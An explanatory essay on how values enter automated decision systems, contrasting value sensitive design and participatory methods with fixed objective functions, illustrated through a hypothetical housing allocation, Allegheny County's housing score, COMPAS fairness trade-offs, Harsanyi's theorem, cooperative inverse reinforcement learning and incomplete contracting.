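# Value-sensitive design and participatory methods as alternatives to fixed ethical objectives in AI systems

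## How values enter an automated decision system

In value sensitive design and participatory design, designers work out what a system should do with help from the people it will affect. Value sensitive design took shape in computing research in the mid-1990s, and participatory design grew out of projects that Scandinavian researchers and trade unions ran in the 1970s. Both now serve as alternatives to fixed ethical objectives, where experts write an ethical goal as a formula before a system goes into use and a computer then finds the decisions that score best on it. The dispute between these methods and the fixed-objective approach is about who chooses the software's values, and when.

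An automated decision system is software that makes, ranks or recommends decisions about people, whether or not a human approves them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes even a score that an officer only sees before deciding. The directive does not cover a program that rejects applicants under 18 where a regulation plainly requires it, because the program takes over no judgement. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) includes technology ranging from a regression on a few numbers to a large language model.

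Soonavala and Tracey (2025), in *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight*, report that jurisdictions across the United States have adopted automated systems to help select which homeless people receive housing. In one of them, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores each household from 1 to 10 and a staff member makes the referral. According to the county's Department of Human Services, in *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), about 800 units became available in 2019, while more than 2,000 eligible households were assessed.

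### A city with two flats

In a much smaller, hypothetical case, a city has two empty flats and three homeless applicants, Ruth, Omar and Lena. A statistical model uses records of past applicants to estimate how each will fare over the next year. All the figures are invented.

| Applicant | Chance of another shelter stay if not housed | The same chance if housed | Reduction from housing | Chance of four or more emergency room visits if not housed |
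|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 20% |
| Omar | 60% | 15% | 45 points | 30% |
| Lena | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 70% |

An objective function is the formula whose value the system makes as large or as small as possible. Suppose the city wants its flats to go where the risk of another shelter stay is highest. Let x be 1 for an applicant who gets a flat and 0 for one who does not. The system then maximises

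80·x(Ruth) + 60·x(Omar) + 40·x(Lena).

A constraint is a condition that any acceptable answer must meet. Here the three x's can add up to at most 2, because there are two flats. The best answer houses Ruth and Omar, for a total of 140.

A threshold is a score above which the system acts. Any threshold between 40% and 60% selects the same two people, so when every applicant needs exactly one flat, maximising the formula gives the same result as ranking people by risk and applying a threshold.

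Nothing in that arithmetic is controversial. The city's values went in earlier, at five points.

### Five places where someone has to choose

The city first decided what problem to give the software, which was who should get the two flats. If it had asked which tenants were close to eviction, the list would have different names. The city also took the number of flats as given, but Liu and colleagues point out that an agency may get closer to its goals by adding resources than by re-sorting the people who compete for them.

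Organisations often make this choice without noticing that it is an ethical one. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Passi and Barocas spent six months observing a corporate data science team and found that its members kept renegotiating the problem as they worked, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. The paper gives the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff but cannot measure personableness, and so settles for predicting sales figures.

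The city would still have to make this choice without software. Agencies that lack a predictive model usually rank people by hand-written priority categories. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (Johnson and Zhang, 2022) compares this approach with algorithmic ranking and finds that the categories used for housing vouchers mix several aims, including ties to the local community, health needs and old ideas about the deserving poor.

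The next choice is the label, the recorded past outcome that the model learns to predict. The city used shelter stays. If it had used frequent emergency room visits, believing them a better sign of a life in danger, the order would have been Lena (70%), Omar (30%), Ruth (20%). Ruth would have dropped from first place to last and lost her flat, though nothing about her had changed. A label can also disadvantage people without anyone intending it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a company that treats seldom being late as the mark of a good employee. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, and so are late more often, the label counts against them however well they do the job.

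The best-known case comes from American health care, where a hospital used predicted medical costs to choose patients for extra care. Black patients generally incur lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the score favoured white patients over sicker Black patients. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) used a partly synthetic version of the data to train separate models on total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic illnesses. Each model selected the 3% of patients at highest risk. The three models performed nearly the same on the usual measures, with the selected patients' share of all costs and illnesses varying by less than five percentage points. However, the proportion of Black patients selected varied by more than ten points.

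Choosing what to maximise is separate from choosing what to predict. If the city combined its two labels, it would have to decide how much weight to give each. With equal weights, Lena scores 55, Ruth 50 and Omar 45. Ruth overtakes Lena once shelter stays carry more than five-ninths of the weight.

Allegheny County made a choice of this kind in 2025. Its score had been based on predictions of mental health hospital stays, jail bookings and frequent emergency room visits. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes an update that added future homelessness and gave it half the total weight. The update improved targeting, since the share of households scoring 8 to 10 that would experience homelessness without housing support rose from 41% to 56%. But women's share of the single applicants with the top score fell from 30% to 23%, which the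 department attributes to men's higher risk of homelessness. The department concluded that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources". That conclusion is also a value judgement, because homeless women might consider a seven-point fall substantial.

No weighting of the two labels puts Omar first. He comes first only if the city ranks people by benefit, meaning how far a flat would lower each person's risk, instead of by need. The order is then Omar (45 percentage points), Lena (30), Ruth (20). Housing Omar and Lena prevents 0.75 shelter stays on average, compared with 0.65 for housing Ruth and Omar. But Ruth, who is worst off, then gets no flat and has an 80% chance of another shelter stay.

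According to Liu and colleagues, putting the neediest first fits common ideas of need and desert, while ranking by benefit does more good per flat. They ask agencies to debate the choice openly. Benefit is also harder to estimate, since nobody observes the same person both housed and unhoused in the same year. Allegheny County trained its model only on people who did not receive housing, so its score measures need. The department reasons that the people most likely to be homeless are also the most likely to be helped, because its housing programmes almost eliminate the risk. If that is true for everyone, both rules produce the same ranking, but it is not true for someone like Ruth, whose risk stays high even with a flat.

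The same tension exists in public housing, even without a predictive model. In *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design*, Waldinger (2019) used waiting-list data from Cambridge, Massachusetts, to simulate different allocation rules and found a trade-off between the total gain to tenants and reaching the poorest applicants. The best rule depended on how much weight society puts on redistribution, which cannot be determined from the data.

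Constraints also carry values. Suppose the city kept the original ranking by shelter risk but required at least one flat to go to a household with children. Only Lena has a child, so the flats would go to Ruth and Lena, and Omar would lose his place to someone with a lower risk. The city could instead have written its concern for children into the objective as bonus points. Ten points would leave Lena third with 50, and thirty would raise her to 70, above Omar.

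Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, explain why the two versions behave differently. A constraint is categorical, so it must be met whatever the effect on other goals, but it gives no reason to do more than meet it. Their example is a developer who must include some rent-stabilised units in a profitable tower and includes exactly the minimum. An objective always gives a reason to do better, but other goals can outweigh it. Fairness metrics, numerical tests of whether a system treats groups equally, can be used as either constraints or objectives.

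The remaining choice is where to set the cut-off. Suppose the city replaces its two flats with a rent subsidy that has no fixed number of places. A cut-off at 70% shelter risk admits Ruth alone, one at 50% adds Omar, and one at 35% admits all three. Lowering the cut-off means paying for more people who would have managed anyway, but turning away fewer who will be back in a shelter. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes the same point about medical diagnosis, where moving the threshold for recommending treatment is a value judgement because it changes how often each kind of error happens.

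In practice, capacity often determines the cut-off, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges, but it does not determine how to share out a shortage. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare serving groups strictly in order of rank with giving each group a set share of the budget. For example, with 100 high-risk applicants, 200 medium-risk applicants and 150 flats, strict ranking houses everyone in the high-risk group and 25% of the medium-risk group, while a 60:40 split of the flats houses 90% and 30%. If the supply falls to 110 flats, strict ranking still houses the whole high-risk group but only 5% of the medium-risk group, while the split houses 66% and 22%. Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking the relative gap in people's chances can grow without limit as resources shrink. A cut-off that looked reasonable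 in a good year can therefore become very harsh in a bad one, even if the formula stays the same.

### Who makes these choices, and when

Together these choices make up the system's specification. When the objective is fixed, the city's analysts, lawyers and elected officials set it and its constraints before the system goes live, and do not revisit them with the people affected.

Under value sensitive design, the designers investigate the choices with stakeholders. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) describes a cycle that designers repeat. They identify the values at stake and the people concerned, study how those people understand and rank the values, and examine which values a given technical design supports or hinders. The people concerned include direct stakeholders, such as the caseworker who reads the scores, and indirect stakeholders,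 such as Ruth, Omar and Lena, who never use the system but are affected by its results. These three would inform the designers, who could still make the final decisions.

Participatory design goes further by giving the people affected a share in the decision. Applicants and caseworkers might reject shelter stays as a label, or decide that the city should not score people at all. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to workers' democratic right to shape the tools that change their work, and extend that right to anyone affected by an AI system.

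In a mixed approach, participants supply the objective and a computer optimises it. The city might show people pairs of imaginary applicants, ask which should come first, and infer from the answers how heavily to weigh shelter stays. The result depends largely on whom the city asks. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) applies a method of this sort to housing in Los Angeles, but it elicits the preferences of the policy-makers in charge, not those of the applicants. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) raises a deeper objection. Using the assignment of pupils to schools as its example, it argues that satisfying individual preferences as fully as possible may hold back progress towards a just distribution.

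The mixed approach shows the difference between a formal rule and a fixed one. A rule is formal if someone has written it as a formula, and fixed if the people it affects cannot reopen it. A housing officer's informal habit of favouring local families may last for decades, while a formula can come from applicants and change every year at their request. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) suggests interviewing decision-makers about their values, drafting an objective from their answers, and refining it with them until it reflects what they care about.

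An objective can be revised and still be fixed, if designers revise it by themselves. Allegheny County's process is only partly participatory. The department held five focus groups with homeless clients in early 2020, before the system launched that August, and it promises to take feedback from clients and providers into account. But the last meeting it lists was in May 2020, and an internal team carried out the 2025 update.

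### Where the approaches disagree

People disagree about whether anyone can settle an ethical objective before a system is used. A rule fixed in advance lets Ruth see how the city will treat her and is harder for a well-connected applicant to bend. Elmqvist and colleagues, however, hold that the design of an AI system "cannot be finalized up front" and that people must keep negotiating it as they live with it. For example, the city may discover only after a year of lettings that its shelter records miss everyone who sleeps in a car.

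The city must also decide how much authority to give applicants. It can ask for their views and keep the final say, or it can bind itself to what they decide. Researchers who favour participation disagree about which of these they mean, as Elmqvist and colleagues note. Participants also have different interests. Ruth does best if shelter stays weigh heavily and Lena does best if emergency visits do, while Omar would rather the city ranked applicants by benefit, so someone has to choose how to settle these differences.

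Participation does not always change decisions. If workshops moved the weight on shelter stays from 80% to 70%, the flats would still go to Ruth and Omar. At 60%, Lena would replace Omar. Timing also matters, and according to earlier research that Elmqvist and colleagues review, most participation in AI projects comes after developers have made the core design decisions.

The last disagreement is over systems with no defined community. The city can invite people from its list of applicants to a meeting, but the developer of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies build products on, has no such list. Elmqvist and colleagues argue for participation but concede that training these models involves barriers of capital and scale that no community-based process can realistically overcome. They focus mainly on the specialised systems that people build on top of these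 models.

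## The case for writing ethics as an objective function

Suppose a caseworker picks the tenants for the city's two flats by judgement, and Lena suspects she lost out because she has a child. If she asks, the caseworker might lie or might not know. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) bases its defence of written objectives on this problem. It cites behavioural research suggesting that people often choose automatically and put their reasons together afterwards, so even a truthful witness may be unable to tell a court what rule they applied.

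If software ranked the applicants, a lawyer for one of them could delete the client's child from the record, run the software again and see whether the client's place changed. A caseworker can't repeat a decision in this way. The lawyer could also find out which data the designers used and exactly what they set the software to maximise. None of this requires reading the code, which would not settle much anyway, since in general the only way to learn what a program will do is to run it.

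Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues separate two programs that people often confuse. A training program searches past records for the scoring rule that best meets an objective, and a screening program applies that rule to each new applicant. If women receive fewer flats, an investigator can therefore check whether the cause is the objective, the information the designers supplied, the scoring rule, or differences in women's circumstances that arise outside the process. In Allegheny County, anyone can connect the fall in women's share of top scores to the new weight on future homelessness, because the department published the change. A gradual shift in caseworkers' habits could have had the same effect without anyone noticing.

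Investigators can examine human decision-makers too, through sworn statements, testimony and tests for bias. But this almost certainly costs more than examining a model, according to *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025).

A written rule also treats people with the same record in the same way, and it leaves less room for the unconscious bias common in unstructured decisions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues describe earlier research on pretrial release in New York, where an algorithm was better at telling high-risk from low-risk defendants. By detaining the riskiest people first, the courts could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would have benefited most.

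These advantages are not automatic. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues want the law to require organisations to store their training data and every component of the system, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. They call the people who build algorithms the "Achilles' heel" of those algorithms, because the builders choose the outcome to predict, the inputs and the sample. They want regulators and courts to scrutinise those choices, but they give the people whom the system scores no particular part in making them.

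### Maximising benefit within a limit

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, give the usual form of a written ethical objective. Their example is the decision to detain or release a defendant before trial. The court should

maximise E[ d(X) · (Y − c) ]

subject to | FPR(a) − FPR(b) | ≤ δ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- X is what the court knows about a defendant, such as age and criminal record.
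- d(X) is the decision rule. It gives the probability of detaining a defendant with those characteristics, and is usually 0 or 1.
- Y is 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime on release and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows Y in advance, so the software estimates its probability from X.
- c, a number between 0 and 1, is the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented.
- E is the average over all defendants.
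- FPR(a) and FPR(b) are the false positive rates in groups a and b, meaning the share of people who would not have committed a violent crime but whom the court detains anyway.
- δ is the largest gap between the groups that policymakers will accept.

Without the constraint, the best rule is to detain everyone whose estimated risk is above c. If policymakers would accept detaining up to five people to prevent one violent crime, c is 0.2 and the cut-off is 20%. So this judgement determines the threshold, which the city with two flats seemed to choose separately.

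Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule under the constraint is still a cut-off, but generally a different one for each group. A court might detain white defendants above a 10% risk and Black defendants only above 20%. The constraint narrows the gap in wrongful detention, but two people with the same estimated risk can receive different treatment.

"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimates the trade-off between public safety and racial equality in pretrial detention, using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and always detaining 30% of them. Applying a single risk cut-off to everyone would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. If detention rates in this group were equalised across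 races, 14% of the people in detention would be low-risk defendants whom the single cut-off would have released. Higher-risk defendants would go free in their place, and violent crime by released defendants would rise by an estimated 7%.

A judge working by instinct also makes a trade-off of this kind, but never has to put a number on it. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) propose minimising a total of errors weighted by cost (c) while keeping the gap in false negative rates within a small tolerance (δ). They see an advantage in making the ethical choice of error costs explicit. People still have to choose c and δ, and no quantity of court records would reveal the right values.

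### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

An objective of this kind adds up gains and losses across people. The best-known argument for adding them comes from the economist John Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, a sympathetic introduction, calls his work a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory.

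Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the theorem before criticising the use that AI researchers make of it. It assumes that each person ranks uncertain prospects consistently enough for a utility function to represent the ranking, so that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility. The planner, who may be an official or an AI system, must be equally consistent. Everyone must agree on the probabilities. Finally, the planner must respect unanimity: if everybody prefers one prospect the planner prefers it too, and if nobody minds which they get, neither does the planner. It follows that the planner's utility function has the form

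U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where x is an outcome, U₁(x) is the first person's utility from it, and w₁ is a weight that stays the same whatever the outcome.

Because of unanimity, the planner's valuation can depend only on the individual utilities. Each person values a coin toss between two outcomes exactly halfway between the outcomes themselves, and so does the planner. The planner's valuation must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, because no other way of combining them always preserves halfway points.

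Under these assumptions, a planner who does not mind whether Ruth or Omar gets the last flat must also see no advantage in tossing a coin for it. Anyone who thinks the toss is fairer has to give up one of the assumptions, most likely the one about the planner's consistency.

The assumptions do not determine the weights. Suppose Ruth and Omar each have a utility of 1 for getting the last flat and 0 for not getting it. With equal weights, the planner is indifferent between them. But a utility function only represents a person's choices, and multiplying it by ten leaves every choice unchanged. If the planner writes Omar's utilities as 10 and 0, equal weights give Omar the flat. To pick the right scale, someone has to compare how much the flat matters to Ruth with how much it matters to Omar.

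Economists are still working on this gap. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) confirms that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the size of the utility numbers means something in itself. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) traces the problem to the unit of comparison. There are generally many valid units, and the weights depend on which one the planner selects. Harsanyi favoured equal weights because he thought an impartial planner should imagine having the same chance of being anyone. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights from additional axioms. Both are serious arguments for treating people equally, but they are ethical arguments, which people can reject.

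Refusing to compare people does not help, because it leaves a planner with only each person's ranking of the options. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that, as the economist Kenneth Arrow showed, no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can respect unanimity, rank any two options without regard to the others, and avoid making one person a dictator.

### Why fairness metrics conflict

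The constraint raises a different problem, because designers must choose which gap between groups to limit. This choice became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which made the program, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, because an equally reliable label can produce such a gap when the groups reoffend at different rates.

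In a group of N people, a share p, called the base rate, will reoffend. The software flags some people as high risk. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of future reoffenders it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of everyone else it flags. Precision (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

The software then makes N·p·TPR correct flags and N·(1−p)·FPR wrong ones. If precision is 60%, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones, and in general the ratio of wrong flags to correct flags is (1−PPV)/PPV. So

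(1−p)·FPR / (p·TPR) = (1−PPV)/PPV,

and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, only the first term on the right differs, so their false positive rates must differ. For example, suppose that precision and the true positive rate are both 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 30% and 50%.

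| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 300 | 500 |
| Will not reoffend | 700 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 200 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 40% |

An innocent member of group B is more than twice as likely to be flagged, although the software is equally precise and thorough in both groups.

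The designers could remove the gap by discarding four of every seven flags in group B at random. The false positive rate there would fall to 17% and precision would stay at 60%, but the software would catch only 26% of group B's future reoffenders. They could also raise group A's rate to 40% by wrongly flagging another 160 people, which would help nobody. With better data on group B, they might keep catching 60% of its reoffenders while cutting the wrong flags from 200 to 86. That would be an improvement, but precision in group B would rise to 78%, so a flag would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

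In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Because these rates differed, any cut-off that made the program equally precise for both groups would also produce some imbalance in its error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They considered three conditions. A score should be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. People who will reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who will not. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is approximately true. The proof doesn't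 depend on software, so a panel of judges estimating risks would face the same conflict.

Writing objectives down shows when they conflict. A system usually cannot be fair in every sense, and calculating its error rates makes this clear. Unstated judgement has the same limitation, which goes unnoticed only because nobody calculates the error rates.

The result does not show which metric to choose, or who should choose it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan say they do not intend to recommend how to handle such conflicts. Amsterdam, for instance, could not have used the equation to choose a metric for its welfare checks. The equation also takes the base rates as given. If the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, the recorded difference exaggerates the real one, and equal precision on those records is a poor guide to fairness.

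The result also leaves room to argue about things other than these metrics, such as the consequences of being flagged. Chouldechova showed that under a simple policy that gives flagged people a longer penalty, the average difference between groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in flagging rates. If a flag adds ten months in the example above, people in group B who would not have reoffended serve on average 2.3 months longer than their counterparts in group A. If it adds two months, the difference is about two weeks. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also mention supporting released defendants with social services, or replacing detention with supervision. A designer whose job is to choose a metric may never consider such changes, though they might well be the first thing a defendant raises.

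### Objectives that a system learns

Defenders of the formal approach answer that the system can learn these undetermined numbers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. Only the human knows θ, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does.

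In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is higher. When the robot sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. It then makes 90 staples, because they are worth 75 on average and the mixed batch is worth only 50.

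The human can do better by teaching. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly more valuable. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. A human who thought only about this turn would make two staples, and a robot that expected such behaviour would follow with 90 more, worth 45.9. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 now but can lead the robot to make the mixed batch, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best human strategy can differ from demonstrating the task well. In simulations with 500 different reward settings, instructive demonstrations also taught a navigating robot more than expert ones did.

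In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later made the calculations much faster and relaxed the assumption that the human behaves rationally. The goal of this line of work is to build machines that, in the words of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

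This improves on an objective that designers write once. A mistaken guess about θ does no lasting harm if the system keeps learning, and users influence the result by acting. But in this model θ never changes, and one human already knows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of several humans with competing objectives to future work, and housing is such a case. Software that learns from the caseworker will converge on the caseworker's θ, but if it learns from Ruth, Omar and Lena, it will find three values of θ, and the problem of the missing weights returns.

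### Incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, go further and conclude that no one can write a complete objective. They compare a system's reward function to an employment contract. An ideal contract would specify the right reward for every action in every circumstance, but economists and lawyers have long accepted that such contracts are usually impossible. People cannot foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Parties also sometimes leave gaps on purpose, because they plan to renegotiate when they know more or because they trust a judge to fill them.

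Designers misspecify rewards because they overlook side effects, run out of time, or care about things that no available technique can teach a machine. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore describe misspecified rewards as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" rather than as mere mistakes.

They borrow an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around it. The contract is just as incomplete as the reward function, but customs and laws fill the gap, because the worker knows that the employer, a court or the neighbours would treat a broken vase as the worker's fault.

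The city's software could also follow a rule that leaves out something important. Suppose Ruth is in hospital on the day the city offers her a flat, and the rule is to move to the next name after 48 hours. A sensible caseworker would hold the offer. The designers could add an exception for hospital stays, but someone else will miss the deadline because of a funeral or a stolen phone.

Economists have found that it can be better to weaken the reward for a measurable task when an equally important task is hard to measure. Paying teachers by test results, for instance, encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving. For the same reason, adding more precise measures to an AI system's objective can make its behaviour worse.

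Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want to build machines that can predict which actions a community would condemn and treat those actions as costly. They distinguish this from learning preferences, because a community's rules emerge from how its members deal with one another, not just from what each member wants. They also concede that any coherent measure of social welfare requires collective judgements about which values to pursue, and so will conflict with some people's values. Their approach therefore depends on institutions outside the formula. It works best where a community already has settled norms, such as those against breaking vases. But a community may have no settled norm for the machine to predict about whether the neediest applicant should come before the one who would benefit most.

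### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that an objective should contain preferences, however well a system learns them. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and circumstances, and these preferences are often incomplete or unstable. People also adapt their preferences to what they can get. After years of refusals, Ruth might say she would be content with a regular shelter bed, and a system that learned from her answers would record that a flat matters little to her.

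*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences form partly through interaction with the AI system itself. If satisfying expressed preferences is the whole goal, there is no way to distinguish a system that respects people from one that succeeds by changing what they want.

The question people are asked also matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, which would be a fair guide to what they enjoy but a poor guide to whether the model ought to do it, because users might answer differently if they also considered the writers. Similarly, if most of the people who label harmful content miss a particular kind of abuse, averaging their judgements makes the system likely to miss it too. Pooling many labellers' comparisons, the standard way to train language models, amounts to a Borda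 count, a voting rule that scores options by their place in each person's ranking. Developers who do this have adopted an aggregation rule, whether or not they thought about it.

A defender of written objectives can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto, or giving more weight to the people a harm affects most. Designers can write a veto as a constraint and extra weight as a coefficient. The criticism is a strong objection to the idea that preferences can supply the content of an objective, but a much weaker objection to writing one.

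They also accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. The city's software has a narrow task as well, but they accept reward functions only in situations without sharp moral dilemmas, and allocating two flats among three homeless people is such a dilemma. For contested cases, they want systems to follow standards that suit each system's role and that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on. This is close to participatory specification, although they reach it by criticizing decision theory.

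### Vagueness that more data cannot remove

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) explains why learning cannot settle some questions. It distinguishes uncertainty, where an answer exists but the system lacks information, from indeterminacy, where people have not yet established any standard that would make an answer correct.

Suppose the city asks whether Ruth or Lena is in greater need. On one philosophical view of vagueness, the question has a correct answer that the city does not know. It is then sensible to learn from people's choices, as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning does. On a second view, the risk of homelessness and the risk of a medical emergency are too different in kind to measure on a single scale, and people who hold this view tend to reject the specification altogether. On a third view, "need" means whatever a community uses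 it to mean, and doctors, caseworkers and applicants use it differently. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with research on fairness metrics, which tries to settle the matter by measuring whether outcomes are equitable. They consider each response partial.

Dobbe and colleagues call a choice hard when the options matter about equally but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. An individual can resolve such a choice by deciding what to stand for. When the choice affects several groups with different interests and unequal power, they regard resolving it as political. They ask developers to make explicit commitments to stakeholders about what the system is for, and to provide channels for dissent, meaning objections to the specification itself. A learning system might treat such an objection as noise because it does not resemble earlier feedback.

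Their framework is conceptual and has no rule for deciding between dissenters who want opposite things, as Ruth and Lena do. A specification that anyone can challenge is also less predictable for the people who rely on it. Even if we call a choice political, someone still has to make it, and a written formula is then still the easiest way to check whether officials kept to what they agreed.

The two sides are closer here than they appear, since a written rule makes dissent easier by giving people something to object to. They disagree about what should happen after the objection. With the stored data that Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues call for, Lena's lawyer could show exactly how much the city's formula favours shelter stays over emergency visits. But if that weighting is lawful and only the city's analysts can change it, Lena would still have no say in the next allocation, even though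 she would know why she lost the flat.

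## Value sensitive design: finding and weighing values during design

If the city had used value sensitive design, it would have asked for Lena's views before choosing a formula. The method goes back to a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn on responsibility and computer systems, and Friedman first used the name in a 1996 article. In 1999 the two joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up a research laboratory (Friedman and Hendry, *Value Sensitive Design*, 2019).

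The founders of value sensitive design start from the claim that technology favours some values over others. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) gives the example of a shared online calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail. This makes it easy for colleagues to hold one another to account but hard for them to keep an appointment private. People also decide how to use a technology, within the limits set by its design. A screwdriver, for example, is well suited to turning screws and can also dig up weeds, but it cannot be used to ladle soup.

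In value sensitive design, a value is whatever "a person or group of people consider important in life", from clean air to morning tea. The approach concentrates on values with moral weight and includes a list of twelve that often come up in computing, among them privacy, autonomy, informed consent and freedom from bias.

### The three investigations

Designers study these values through conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Friedman and colleagues describe an early project on web browsers that combined all three. It concerned cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. In 2000 a US government report found that 59% of the sites that collected identifying information neither told visitors nor sought their consent. In a poll the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for their consent.

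The researchers began with a conceptual investigation, in which designers work out whom a technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. Drawing partly on the rules for research on human subjects, they broke informed consent into five conditions. A site must disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user must understand them. The user must also be competent to decide, act voluntarily, and have a clear chance to accept or refuse, and to withdraw later.

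In a technical investigation, designers examine how the technology itself supports or hinders a value. The team checked successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999 against the five conditions. Cookies had become more visible and easier to refuse, but users still could not find out what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. By default, the browsers accepted every cookie without notifying the user, as they had in 1995.

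A technical investigation can also produce a new design. The team altered Mozilla, an open-source browser, so that a sidebar entry appeared whenever a site set a cookie. Entries for third-party cookies were red and the rest were green, and users could click an entry to manage that cookie.

An empirical investigation studies people rather than the technology, through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. When the team evaluated its designs this way, it found that informed consent needed a sixth condition, minimal distraction. People who are constantly asked for consent may become numb to the requests, or so annoyed that they accept or refuse by rote. The evaluation therefore changed the researchers' definition of informed consent as well as their software. If they had treated the original five conditions as a fixed objective, the best-scoring browser might have been one that interrupted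 its users at every page.

### Finding out who is affected and what they care about

Designers have to decide early whose values to investigate. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, advise them to list as many groups of indirect stakeholders as possible, then give priority to people whom the technology affects strongly and to large groups that it affects somewhat. They also advise designers to give reasons for leaving any group out. For the two flats, a careful list would include Lena's child, the neighbours, and people who sleep in cars and never reach the waiting list.

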